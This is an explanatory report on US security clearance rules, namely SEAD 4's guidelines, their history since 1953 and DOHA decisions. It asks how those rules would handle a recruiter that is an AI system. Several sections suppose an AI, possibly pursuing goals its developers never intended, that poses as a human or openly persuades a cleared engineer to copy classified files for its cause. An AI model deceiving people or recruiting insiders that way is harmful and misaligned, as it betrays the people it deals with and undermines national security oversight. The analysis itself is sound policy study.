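# US security clearance criteria, foreign influence, and recruiters with no state behind them

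## How the United States decides who may hold a security clearance

A security clearance is the US government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide written for the government by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes three levels. They differ by how much a leak could harm national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see particular information, a clearance holder must also need it for the job.

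The Director of National Intelligence sets government-wide policy on who may hold a security clearance and issues the main rules as numbered directives. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4) contains the 13 guidelines officials use to decide whether a person may receive or keep a clearance, a decision they call adjudication. The Director's office, ODNI, published the text as *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). A companion directive, SEAD 3, lists what the people it covers must report to their security office.

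Both directives took effect in June 2017, and both still seem to be in force in late 2026. In a letter on insider threats, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) tells contractors to follow SEAD 3 and SEAD 4. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) treats SEAD 4 as the current government-wide standard, and ODNI's *Security Executive Agent* web page still lists a toolkit for SEAD 3. None of these sources is an official notice from autumn 2026, so a very recent replacement is possible, but there is no sign of one.

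### Who is covered

The rules apply to every "covered individual", ODNI's term for anyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive position, and anyone applying for either. Covered individuals can be government employees, service members, contractors, subcontractors, consultants, grantees, or people in state, local or private organizations whose work requires classified access. A sensitive position is one whose occupant could do material harm to national security, with or without access to classified information. The main exclusions are the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President.

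The definition depends on a person's job, not on how valuable their knowledge might be to an adversary. It does not cover a researcher at a private AI company who does no government work, even if her employer's secrets are among the most sought-after in the world.

The latest government-wide total is about 5.4 million people eligible for access to classified information as of October 1, 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 5 million of them worked for or with the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The total includes eligible people who were not using their access at the time.

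Today's number is probably higher. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the interagency body that runs vetting reform, shows steady growth in the defense population after a hiring surge in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement. That count includes people who have left but remain eligible. Clearance data are generally poor. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete.

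### One applicant's path

Suppose a defense contractor wants a 27-year-old engineer for a project that requires a Secret clearance. She is a US citizen, and police arrested her for drunk driving four years ago. She cannot apply for a clearance on her own. A government agency or her employer has to sponsor her, typically after a conditional job offer.

An applicant starts with a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86). In November 2023 the White House budget office approved a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), which asks differently about marijuana, mental health and foreign connections, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). But the changeover has barely begun. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency started using the PVQ in April 2026, for people updating their information, and had collected just over 300 by the end of June, according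 to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The target for using it in every case is September 2027, so a new applicant in late 2026 almost certainly still fills in an SF-86.

Filling in the form is technically voluntary, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) warns on it that the government cannot complete an investigation without the answers, and that people who withhold or falsify information risk losing their job or eligibility, or even being prosecuted. OPM gives this warning because adjudication is, in ODNI's words, "predicated upon individuals providing relevant" information about themselves. A fact the engineer does not know, such as who is really behind an online friendship, can only get into her file from another source.

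The agency then runs quick checks on her credit, identity, citizenship and criminal record. If these look fine, it may grant her an interim clearance or let her start work. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting do not have to wait for the final decision before they start.

The full background investigation takes longer. An investigator checks her answers against records and may interview her and people who know her. DCSA conducts about 95 percent of these investigations for the whole government. According to the Performance Accountability Council, first investigations between April and June 2026 took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those requiring Secret clearances, and 82 days for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret clearances. An adjudicator, not the investigator,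 then decides whether to grant the clearance. DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

### How the adjudicator decides

The adjudicator evaluates the file under these 13 guidelines:

- A (Allegiance to the United States): support for sabotage, terrorism or other illegal action against the government
- B (Foreign Influence): ties to people, businesses or property abroad
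- C (Foreign Preference): acting as though another country came first
- D (Sexual Behavior): sexual conduct that is criminal or leaves someone open to coercion
- E (Personal Conduct): dishonesty, rule-breaking and secrets that others could exploit
- F (Financial Considerations): debts and unexplained wealth
- G (Alcohol Consumption): drinking that leads to trouble or poor judgment
- H (Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse): illegal drugs and misused medicines
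- I (Psychological Conditions): conditions that may impair judgment or reliability
- J (Criminal Conduct): crimes, with or without a conviction
- K (Handling Protected Information): breaking the rules that keep secrets safe
- L (Outside Activities): jobs or volunteer work that could conflict with security duties
- M (Use of Information Technology): misuse of computer systems

Each guideline states a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. The adjudicator looks for facts that match the disqualifying conditions, then checks whether any of the mitigating conditions apply.

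The engineer's arrest fits Guideline G, under which even a single drunk-driving incident away from work counts. It also fits Guideline J, under which credible evidence of a crime counts whether or not a court convicted her. In her favor, four years have passed, it was a single incident, and she can show that she has changed her drinking since. ODNI assigns no points to these conditions, so the adjudicator has to judge whether the mitigation meets the concern. For one old arrest that she disclosed, it probably does.

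Leaving the arrest off the form would put her in a much worse position, because deliberately omitting a relevant fact is itself a disqualifying condition under Guideline E. The most obvious way to mitigate the omission is to correct the record promptly, before anyone confronts her.

Adjudicators do not run the guidelines as 13 separate tests. Under the whole-person concept they weigh all the reliable information about someone, past and present, favorable and unfavorable. ODNI lists nine factors for weighing conduct:

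- its nature, extent and seriousness
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what she was taking part in
- how often and how recently it happened
- her age and maturity at the time
- how far she took part voluntarily
- whether she has reformed
- her motivation
- the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
- the likelihood that it will continue or recur

The factors on motivation and pressure matter most for recruitment. Neither requires a foreign source, so an adjudicator can consider pressure from anyone. But adjudicators use these factors to weigh conduct that has already come to light. Being open to pressure is not a disqualifying condition just because it is on this list, and the adjudicator must still tie it to something in one of the guidelines.

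The concept can help or hurt an applicant. Several small problems can add up to a refusal even if none would justify one alone, and a single serious problem can also be enough. Walsh and colleagues point out that very few things disqualify a person automatically. The clearest case is the Bond Amendment, a statute that forbids agencies to grant or renew eligibility for an addict or a current unlawful user of controlled substances, with no waiver available.

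At the end, the adjudicator must decide whether eligibility is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The engineer does not get the clearance if the adjudicator is still unsure after reading all her mitigating evidence. This is close to the reverse of a criminal trial. The government does not have to prove that she would leak anything or that she has broken any law.

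That standard lets an adjudicator act on facts that nobody had in mind in 2017, as long as someone notices them and can connect them to a person's judgment, reliability or loyalty. So the lack of a rule that mentions AI does not by itself mean there is a gap.

Besides recommending a plain yes or no, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that the applicant may lose the clearance after another incident. If the problem is serious but manageable, the agency can attach conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. In rarer cases, it can waive a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern.

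### Appeals and later checks

An applicant who is refused a clearance can usually contest the decision, but the procedure varies by agency. SEAD 4 requires agencies to provide at least the review procedures available under Executive Order 12968, the presidential order on access to classified information, but it creates no new right that a person could enforce in court. For contractors such as the engineer's employer, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which now includes the 2017 guidelines, sets out the procedure. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) holds hearings in these cases.

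Part of the appeals system is currently being corrected. In February 2026 the general counsel of the Department of Defense declared void every decision that DCSA had based on its own personal appearance hearings, because the agency had not met a requirement on appointments. DOHA will review the favorable decisions for errors that may have harmed national security and the unfavorable ones for denials of due process, so the review can help or hurt the individual.

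If the engineer gets her clearance, the vetting continues for as long as she holds it. The government used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years. DCSA ended those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026 in favor of continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks between formal reviews. DCSA (2026) also announced in May that contractor staff must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Between questionnaires, SEAD 3 requires her to report certain events herself. When something worrying comes up, an adjudicator applies the same 13 guidelines again and also considers whether she reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help.

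### If the recruiter were an AI system

Much of this system exists to stop insiders, people with authorized access, from using that access to do harm. Often the concern is that a recruiter will get an insider to act for the recruiter's own ends. Of the 13 guidelines, only B and C concern foreign ties by name. Which guidelines would still apply if the recruiter were an AI system depends on who is behind the AI and what the insider believes about it.

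A foreign intelligence service could run the AI, for example to keep up friendly conversations with hundreds of clearance holders at once. The foreign tie would then be real, because ODNI's definition of a foreign intelligence entity depends on who is conducting intelligence activities against the United States, and a service that uses software instead of an officer still meets it. But the insider may not know whom she is dealing with, and so may see nothing to report.

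An AI system with no government behind it could also pose as a human, perhaps in pursuit of a goal that its developers never intended. If it befriended the engineer and claimed to be a Canadian living in Toronto, she might report a foreign contact who does not exist. If it claimed to be an American living in Ohio, she would correctly conclude that she had no foreign contact to report, but she would wrongly think this was because her friend was American.

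Or the AI could be open about what it is and ask for her help with a cause it presents as good, such as exposing a danger officials are hiding from the public. It would not need to pay or threaten her, and she might have no debts or secrets. If she copied classified files for it without authorization, Guidelines K and M would plainly apply, since neither requires a foreign tie. It is much less clear whether any rule would apply earlier, while she was only talking to it and starting to agree.

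## From suspect associations in 1953 to foreign ties, money and coercion in 1995

In the 1950s, a federal employee could lose her job for sympathizing with a cause, even if she had not acted on it and the cause was not foreign. Comparing two presidential orders shows most of what has changed between that system and today's. Dwight Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 set the rules for who could work for the government, and Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12968 of 1995 set the rules for who could see classified information.

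### What investigators looked for in 1953

Eisenhower took over a loyalty program that Harry Truman had started in March 1947. It covered every federal employee, and at first an agency needed "reasonable grounds" to believe someone was disloyal before dismissing them. Eisenhower shifted the burden, so that an agency could keep an employee only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Adjudicators apply almost the same phrase today.

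*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) listed what investigators should look for. Some items concerned character, such as dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction and, in the order's words, "sexual perversion". Another was any reason to think that a person might face "coercion, influence, or pressure", from any source, to act against national security. Screening for coercion is therefore much older than the 1995 order, and it did not begin as a rule about foreign intelligence services.

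The other criteria mostly concerned loyalty, which investigators judged by a person's associations as well as her acts. They looked for "sympathetic association" with spies, foreign agents, anarchists, revolutionists, or anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force. They also looked for membership in, or sympathetic association with, "any foreign or domestic organization" that was totalitarian, Fascist, Communist or subversive. Eisenhower did not define sympathetic association, and it could count against an employee who had not joined any organization.

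### The Attorney General's list

Agencies relied on a list kept by the attorney general to decide which organizations were subversive. *Prelude to McCarthyism* (Goldstein, 2006) reconstructs the list's history from government records. The government had used a secret list of 47 organizations during the Second World War. Truman's administration published a list of about 90 in December 1947, and the total eventually reached almost 300, according to the History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*.

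The Justice Department gave the organizations no notice and no hearing. It assigned 33 lawyers to the work full time for about six weeks in the autumn of 1947, and by December they had considered 449 organizations. They carried over the wartime list without reviewing it, although the files on some of the groups were incomplete or missing. One draft standard would have counted an organization as subversive partly for "consistently opposing" laws meant to strengthen national security. Two lawyers who drafted another set of criteria understood them to be "elastic and flexible". Goldstein found no evidence that the department ever adopted any criteria.

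Officially the list was only for screening federal employees. But state governments, defense contractors and hotels started using it too, as did the Treasury for tax exemptions and the State Department for passports. Tom Clark, who published the list as attorney general, said in 1961, when he was a Supreme Court justice, that perhaps the government should have heard the organizations before listing them.

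Clark had told Truman's loyalty commission that the government employed about two dozen Communists. The commission recommended investigating all two million federal employees anyway, arguing that even one disloyal person was a serious threat.

### Two men who lost their jobs

Cole was a food and drug inspector in New York. In November 1953 his department suspended him without pay, alleging that he had associated closely with reported Communists, given money and services to a subversive organization, and attended its social gatherings. He declined to answer the charges, and the department dismissed him. The government later conceded that he had no access to secrets.

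In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful. A 1950 statute let agencies dismiss people "in the interest of the national security" with no outside appeal, and Eisenhower had extended it to the whole government. The Court held that the statute covered only sensitive positions. An agency could still dismiss a food inspector for doubtful loyalty, but only through the ordinary civil service procedure, which allowed a veteran such as Cole to appeal. The ruling left the association criteria unchanged. Today's definition of a covered individual is likewise limited roughly to people in sensitive positions.

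William Greene was the general manager of an engineering company that built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy, and he had held Top Secret clearances. A review board cleared him in 1952, but in April 1953 the secretary of the Navy barred him from the Navy's classified work without a hearing. The company had to let him go. He had earned $18,000 a year, and the best job he could then find was as a draftsman at $4,400.

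The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) reproduces the charges, which all dated from the 1940s. Greene had belonged to a bookshop association on the attorney general's list, invested about $1,000 in a radio station that reportedly had Communist shareholders, and attended a dinner held by an alleged Communist front. Several members of the Supreme Court had also attended a dinner held by the group. Many of the acquaintances cited against him were friends of his ex-wife. Hearing panel members asked witnesses whether she slept on a board and whether they would expect a hostess to wear overalls.

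Some of the charges against Greene raised reasonable concerns. He had dealt with Soviet embassy officials, and he and his company's executives testified that he did so to sell them the company's products. He also knew Nathan Silvermaster, his ex-wife's superior at the Department of Agriculture, whom the government had identified as a member of a Soviet spy ring. An investigator today would want to ask about both. But none of the 13 charges was that he had given anyone a secret. He never saw the statements against him or questioned the people who had made them.

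The justices ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorized a clearance program that took away people's livelihoods without letting them confront and cross-examine their accusers. They did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a program. The President could therefore fix the program himself, and Eisenhower did so in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which covers industry employees' access to classified information. Hearings for contractors are still based on that order.

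### The end of the list

Neither ruling abolished the list. The government dropped it in 1974, during Richard Nixon's presidency, according to MTSU's *Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*. Nixon's order, which *"The List" is Ended* quotes, also forbade agencies to designate new organizations or circulate the old names.

Nixon also rewrote the criterion on membership. Under the amended *Executive Order 10450* (1953), membership counted only if it was knowing and came with the "specific intent" of furthering the organization's aims, or if the person took an active part. The organization also had to unlawfully advocate or practice violence to deny other people their rights, or seek to overthrow the government by unlawful means. He dropped the words "Communist", "Fascist" and "subversive". Sympathetic association with spies, anarchists and revolutionists remained a separate criterion.

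The government once screened for causes, but it gave up most of that screening because of what it had done to people like Greene and Cole. Part of the difficulty was that far more people sympathize with a cause than would leak secrets for it, so an investigator who looks for sympathy will mostly find harmless people. A rule meant to catch the engineer while she was only starting to agree with an AI system would have the same problem. It might catch her, but it would also catch many people who had merely found the AI's argument persuasive.

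### Aldrich Ames and the 1995 order

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. He sold secrets to Moscow until FBI agents arrested him outside his home on February 21, 1994, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) recounts. He spied for money rather than for a cause. Fandom's *Aldrich Ames*, a user-written article and so not the best authority, puts the cost of his divorce at about $46,000, and Ames later said that this financial pressure first made him think of spying. Investigators found about $1.3 million that his salary could not explain.

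The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* quotes the Senate committee's finding that the CIA was "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct among its employees".

By early May 1994 senators had introduced six bills in response. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1995) attributes the law that Clinton signed in October 1994 to the Ames case. Congress gave him 180 days to set uniform standards for access to classified information. He missed that deadline by almost four months, signing the order on August 2, 1995.

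Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires that an eligible person's history show loyalty, honesty, reliability, discretion and sound judgment, among other qualities, "as well as freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". The order does not limit the conflicting allegiances or the coercion to those involving foreign governments. Someone could fail this standard because their first loyalty was to a domestic movement or because a neighbor was blackmailing them. Devotion to an AI system's cause might also count as a conflicting allegiance, though an adjudicator would still have to find a matching condition in the guidelines.

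Most of the new machinery concerned money. Everyone with access must consent in writing to let investigators see their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent lasts as long as the access does, and for three years afterwards. Investigators can rely on it in any of three situations:

- There are reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be disclosing classified information to a foreign power or its agent.
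- The person seems to have excessive debts, or wealth that nothing else explains.
- A foreign power has obtained classified information, and the person had the capability and opportunity to disclose it.

Ames could have met the second condition twice, first with his debts and then with his unexplained wealth. He met the third once the CIA knew it was losing its Soviet agents.

Employees who handle the most sensitive material must also file a financial disclosure report that covers their spouse and dependent children, and some must do so every year. This group includes people who know the identities of covert agents and people who work with codes and ciphers. Ames had sold agents' identities, and his wife pleaded guilty alongside him. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had sold codes and ciphers to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1985. Agencies may ask the Treasury to search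 its records of large cash transactions and foreign bank accounts. Under Clinton's order, employees are also expected to report doubts about a colleague, which is a fairly direct answer to the Senate's complaint about tolerance.

Congress and Clinton chose to emphasize foreign powers in these rules. Two of the three conditions for using the consent require a foreign power, as does the duty in the 1994 law to tell the FBI immediately when classified information may have been compromised. They were writing rules that would have caught Ames, who sold secrets to Moscow. Eisenhower's list had also included foreign agents, but alongside many kinds of domestic suspects, which Nixon had since cut down.

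If the engineer copied files for an AI system with no government behind it and took no money, she would meet none of the three conditions. Agencies could still consider "any matter" that bears on whether a person should have access, and they would keep whatever powers other laws give them. But the tool that Congress and Clinton created to catch spies like Ames would probably be unavailable until somebody suspected that a foreign power was involved.

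The duty to report a suspicious approach is broader. Employees must report contacts with "persons, including foreign nationals" who seek unauthorized access to classified information, so the duty covers approaches by Americans too. In 1995, no one had to consider whether software is a "person." The duty begins only when the contact seeks access, which may be long after a friendship has started.

Parts of Clinton's order did not stem from the Ames case. Before Ames was arrested, the Defense Department and the CIA had set up the Joint Security Commission to design a "simplified, more uniform" security system. The order also corrected an old injustice. Screening for vulnerability to coercion, like screening for political causes, had harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Alpha History's *Executive Order 10450 on government employees (1953)* describes how agencies under Eisenhower's order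 purged gay employees on the assumption that Communist agents could blackmail or seduce them. Since 1995, adjudicators may not draw a negative inference from sexual orientation alone or from mental health counseling alone.

Clinton left Eisenhower's 1953 order in force when he issued his own in 1995. The Moynihan Commission complained in *Personnel Security*, part of its 1997 report on government secrecy, that the new order "simply adds another regulatory layer". Barack Obama revoked the 1953 order in January 2017.

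### From one set of guidelines to the next

Clinton gave the Security Policy Board, an interagency body, 180 days to write common guidelines for adjudicators. He approved the guidelines in March 1997, more than a year after the deadline. They already had 13 headings, lettered A to M, in the order adjudicators still use.

The board had to decide how broad the system should be. The Moynihan Commission cites a 1988 report in which RAND asked whether personnel security should concentrate on espionage or also deal with problems such as alcoholism, drug use and debt. The guidelines cover both, and most of them can apply when no spy is involved.

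The White House issued a revised version in December 2005. The main change for foreign ties was in Guideline B, which in 1997 had covered relatives and other close contacts who were not US citizens or who might be subject to duress. From 2005, adjudicators asked whether a foreign contact created a heightened risk of exploitation or pressure, and they had to consider which country was involved. The revision also gave three guidelines milder names. "Security Violations", for example, became "Handling Protected Information".

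In 2008 the Director of National Intelligence applied nearly the same text to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence with extra limits on access. SEAD 4 replaced both versions in 2017 with a single set of guidelines that also covers people in sensitive positions who have no access to classified information. It also removed mere possession of a second passport from the list of disqualifying conditions.

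None of the revisions added a guideline for recruiters who serve no state, and none fully ended the 1953 practice of screening people for the causes they support. Guideline A still counts "association or sympathy" with people, including Americans, who use or advocate illegal force against the government.

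## The guidelines on foreign influence, foreign preference and finances

Guideline B, Foreign Influence, addresses the risk that a foreign contact or interest will divide a person's allegiance or leave her open to manipulation or pressure on behalf of someone foreign. ODNI lists nine conditions that may disqualify a person under it, numbered 7(a) to 7(i) in SEAD 4. Eight of the nine require something to be foreign, but what must be foreign varies.

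| Condition | What it covers | What must be foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Contact, by any method, with a relative, friend, associate or other person | The contact (a citizen or resident of another country) and the source of the risk |
| 7(b) | Connections that set a duty to protect information against a wish to help someone by providing it | The connection and the beneficiary |
| 7(c) | Failure to report an association that the rules require a person to report | The person, group, government or country |
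| 7(d) | Counterintelligence information that points to an unacceptable risk | Nothing |
| 7(e) | Sharing a home with anyone, whatever their citizenship | The source of the risk, but not the housemate |
| 7(f) | Substantial business, financial or property interests | The country or the business |
| 7(g) | Unauthorized association with an agent, associate or employee of a foreign intelligence entity | The entity, on the more natural reading |
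| 7(h) | Signs that someone is trying to make the person more vulnerable | Whoever is trying |
| 7(i) | Conduct that leaves the person open to exploitation, pressure or coercion | The source of the pressure |

Condition 7(a) covers ordinary family ties. A cousin in Lyon meets its first requirement because she lives in France, but the condition applies only if contact with her also creates a "heightened risk" of foreign exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion. Friends whom a person knows only online count too. An American living in Ohio does not count, even if he secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. Condition 7(g) would cover him because it depends on his employer rather than his citizenship, but only if someone knows or suspects who the employer is.

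Paragraph 7(b) covers a person who wants to help without being pressured, which makes it the closest match in Guideline B to recruitment for a cause. But it applies only if she wants to help a foreign person, group or country and has a connection to one.

The housemate condition, 7(e), applies only when the risk is one of foreign influence. An American boyfriend with close relatives in Tehran could meet it, because Iran might reach the clearance holder through him. It would not cover an American boyfriend who was urging her to leak documents to a domestic protest group.

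The remaining condition, 7(d), names no foreign party. Taken literally, it would cover an FBI report that an AI system had spent months cultivating the engineer with the Secret clearance. The FBI would first have to find out about the conversations. But the guideline's opening paragraph describes only foreign dangers, and officials normally use the word "counterintelligence", which appears in 7(d), for work against foreign spies. SEAD 4 does not define the word, so an adjudicator could probably rely on 7(d) in a case involving a recruiter with no state behind it, though the engineer's lawyer could reasonably argue that the adjudicator was wrong.

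A person can answer these concerns in six ways. She can show that:

- her contacts, their activities and their country make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between them and the United States
- her loyalty to the foreign side is minimal, or her American ties are deep enough that she would choose the United States
- the contact is casual and infrequent
- the contact was on government business or had official approval
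- she promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as her agency requires
- her foreign property or business is too small or routine to give anyone a hold over her

### Who counts as a foreign intelligence entity

Condition 7(g) depends on the definition of a foreign intelligence entity. ODNI defines one as any of the "foreign state or non-state organizations or persons" that conduct intelligence activities to acquire US information, impair US intelligence collection, influence US policy or disrupt US systems. The term includes foreign intelligence services and international terrorists.

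The phrase can be read in two ways. In the narrower reading, "foreign" modifies the whole phrase, so a non-state group counts only if it is foreign. In the broader reading, "foreign" modifies only "state", so any non-state group that conducts intelligence activities against the United States counts, including a domestic group such as a militia in Idaho.

The narrower reading is probably right. The term itself begins with "foreign", and so does the first of ODNI's two examples. Guideline E refers to "a foreign intelligence entity or other individual or group", which suggests that ODNI did not think "foreign intelligence entity" covered everybody. The broader reading would also cover too much. Because SEAD 4 does not define "intelligence activities", that reading might come close to including a Washington newspaper that cultivates sources in the Pentagon. The broader reading does have some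 support, since ODNI wrote "international terrorists" rather than "foreign terrorists", and an American can be an international terrorist. The rule that doubts are resolved in favor of national security concerns doubts about a person, not about the meaning of a phrase, so it does not support the broader reading.

Software is also hard to fit under the definition, which covers only organizations and persons. SEAD 4 defines neither term, and lawyers ordinarily use "person" for a human being or a legal body such as a company. Reading the definition to include software is a stretch for a text that took effect in 2017. A cautious adjudicator might still accept the argument that the definition is about conduct, and that several hundred copies of an AI system dividing up the work of collecting secrets are an organization for security purposes.

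If software does not count, the adjudicator has to look for whoever is behind it. That is easy in principle when a foreign service runs the system. But when the system is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, the developer is not conducting intelligence activities, and there may be no one else behind the system.

So an AI system built in California and acting for no one is a foreign intelligence entity only if the adjudicator takes the less natural reading on both points. For a system built in Hangzhou, the adjudicator would only need to accept that software can be an organization or a person, and then decide whether the developer's nationality, the location of the servers or something else makes it foreign.

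### Foreign preference

Guideline C concerns people who act as though they prefer another country to the United States. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), a recruitment and news site for clearance holders, this guideline contained the only major change SEAD 4 made to the earlier rules. Being a dual citizen, or using the rights of a second citizenship, is not disqualifying unless it conflicts with US interests or the person tries to hide it. Applying for another citizenship is still on the list of disqualifying conditions, which is somewhat inconsistent with that rule. The list also includes hiding a foreign passport, entering or leaving the United States without using a US passport, seeking a job with a foreign government or army, and taking steps to renounce US citizenship.

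Condition 10(d)(2) bears more directly on recruitment. It covers acting to serve the interests of a foreign person, group, organization or government in a way that conflicts with US national security. Only the beneficiary has to be foreign. If an AI system persuaded the engineer to send missile data to Taiwan, this condition would apply even if she had never met or spoken to anyone from Taiwan. It would not apply if she came to believe that Taiwan deserves the data but did not act on that belief.

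### One denial and one grant

DOHA, which holds the hearings for contractors' staff, publishes its judges' decisions without the applicants' names. Two decisions from the spring of 2026 show how the test works. In each case, the government first had to produce "substantial evidence" of a disqualifying condition, a lower standard than an ordinary civil suit requires. The applicant then had to prove that the concern was mitigated.

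In *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026), Mark Harvey refused a clearance to a 43-year-old engineer who had worked for a defense contractor for two years. The engineer grew up and studied in Russia, moved to the United States with his family in 2016 and became a citizen in 2022. His mother, his six siblings and his wife's parents still lived in Russia. He spoke to his mother one to three times a month and had given her about $5,000 over the years, partly for dental work. His wife owned a share worth about $52,000 in a condominium that her father rented out.

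None of his immediate relatives worked for the Russian government, though his father-in-law and a sister worked for a company that built power plants for it. The man had not been back since he left. He offered to give up the condominium, and his wife offered to renounce her Russian citizenship. Colleagues and friends vouched for him.

Harvey defined a heightened risk as one greater than the normal risk of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. He found that risk here because of Russia's espionage against the United States, its war in Ukraine and its human rights record. DOHA's Appeal Board puts a "very heavy burden" on applicants with family in a hostile country, and the engineer did not meet it. His phone calls to his relatives could bring him to the attention of Russian intelligence, which could then threaten the relatives. The Board had reasoned in a similar case that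 good character references do not show how someone would react to such a threat.

There was no evidence that anyone in Russia had ever approached him. Harvey also said he was making no finding about the man's loyalty, which the order governing these hearings forbids him to judge.

Charles Hale, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (2026), granted a clearance to a 47-year-old professor at a leading American technology university. The professor came from Spain in 2002 and became a US citizen in 2014. On paper he had far more foreign business than the engineer:

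- He had co-owned two American companies with former doctoral students who were Chinese nationals.
- He had advised a Spanish company with state and European Union funding, for about $750 a month.
- He had joined the advisory board of another such company in exchange for about 0.5 percent of its shares.
- He had sat on an unpaid advisory board at a Spanish ministry, which met once a year.
- He had agreed to advise a research institute where he once studied.

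The government charged him under Guidelines B, C and L, the last of which covers outside activities. Hale found disqualifying conditions under all three but concluded that all of them were mitigated. The government had offered no evidence about Spain, and Hale concluded that it created no heightened risk, although he noted that friendly countries also spy on the United States, especially for science and technology. China was a greater concern. But one former student had left the first company in January 2025, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5 percent. The professor had reported his outside work on his application and updated that information when the government sent him questions, and he had a home, a family and a career in the United States.

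Some of this reasoning is generous to the professor. He resigned from two of the Spanish boards on April 1, 2026, less than two weeks after his hearing. Hale also found that the professor had cut off all contact with his former students, though he had eaten lunch with one of them in December.

The outcomes differ mainly because of the country, and because the professor could end his foreign ties, for example by resigning from a board. The engineer reduced contact with his family, but he still had a mother in Russia.

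Judges in these cases ask how a foreign power could gain a hold over an applicant, and they may deny a clearance to someone they trust. In *ISCR Case No. 17-02684*, Carol Ricciardello wrote that she believed an Afghan-born linguist, who had served American forces at considerable risk to his life, was loyal to the United States. But she denied him a clearance because his wife and eight children were citizens and residents of Afghanistan, and it was too much to expect him to put the United States ahead of them. In *ISCR Case No. 19-03497* (2022), Robert Coacher saw no reason to question the loyalty of a woman who had joined the US Army, but refused her a clearance because her parents lived in China, where her mother worked at a military hospital.

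The risk can also shrink when relatives leave the foreign country. In *ADP Case No. 17-01398*, Braden Murphy applied Guideline B to a woman whose father-in-law had been a senior Afghan diplomat. She was seeking a position of public trust, which is judged by the same test as a clearance. Murphy called heightened risk "a relatively low standard" and found that her case met it, but he approved her because her father-in-law had retired to the United States.

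A judge could not easily do this kind of analysis for a recruiter without a country, because there would be no government whose record he could examine and no relatives within its reach. If an AI system told the engineer from the first section that it was a Canadian living in Toronto, and she reported this, a judge would consider the risk from Canada and probably see little to worry about.

### Debt and unexplained wealth

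None of the conditions in Guideline F, Financial Considerations, has a foreign element. Debt is a concern under the guideline because someone who does not pay her bills may lack judgment or self-control, and because someone who is badly overextended is at greater risk of doing something illegal for money. The conditions include being unable or unwilling to pay debts, living beyond one's means, fraud, failing to file or pay taxes, and borrowing to gamble.

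These conditions apply before any recruiter appears. An adjudicator who finds that the engineer owes $60,000 on credit cards does not need to consider whether the Russian government, a criminal or an AI system might offer to pay off the debt. Guideline F should therefore work about as well against a non-state recruiter as against one working for a foreign state, provided that the recruiter uses money. The engineer can also address the concern by showing that she lost her job or had a medical emergency and acted responsibly, or that she is keeping to a repayment plan.

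Under condition 19(g), unexplained affluence, the money is instead evidence of something that may already have happened. ODNI's examples are a lifestyle, an increase in net worth or money transfers that do not fit a person's known legal income. The government does not have to show where the money came from, and the person can answer the concern by showing a legal source.

Looking for unexplained wealth is a good way to catch someone as well paid as Aldrich Ames, but it is much less useful when the payments are small. Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman working for a Chinese handler, paid a retired Air Force officer named James Fondren between $800 and $1,500 for each of about 30 papers. Fondren wrote them between 1997 and 2008, and he had a Top Secret clearance for much of that time. The payments came to at most about $4,000 a year, which would be hard to notice in anyone's bank account.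 A recruit who takes no payment leaves no financial trace.

### The record of known spies

The guidelines assume that foreign ties, money and vulnerability to pressure help explain why people betray secrets. The best public record for checking this is Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security. Herbig studied 209 Americans whom the government convicted or prosecuted for espionage and related crimes, or against whom there was clear evidence, and grouped them by when they began.

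| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Had foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
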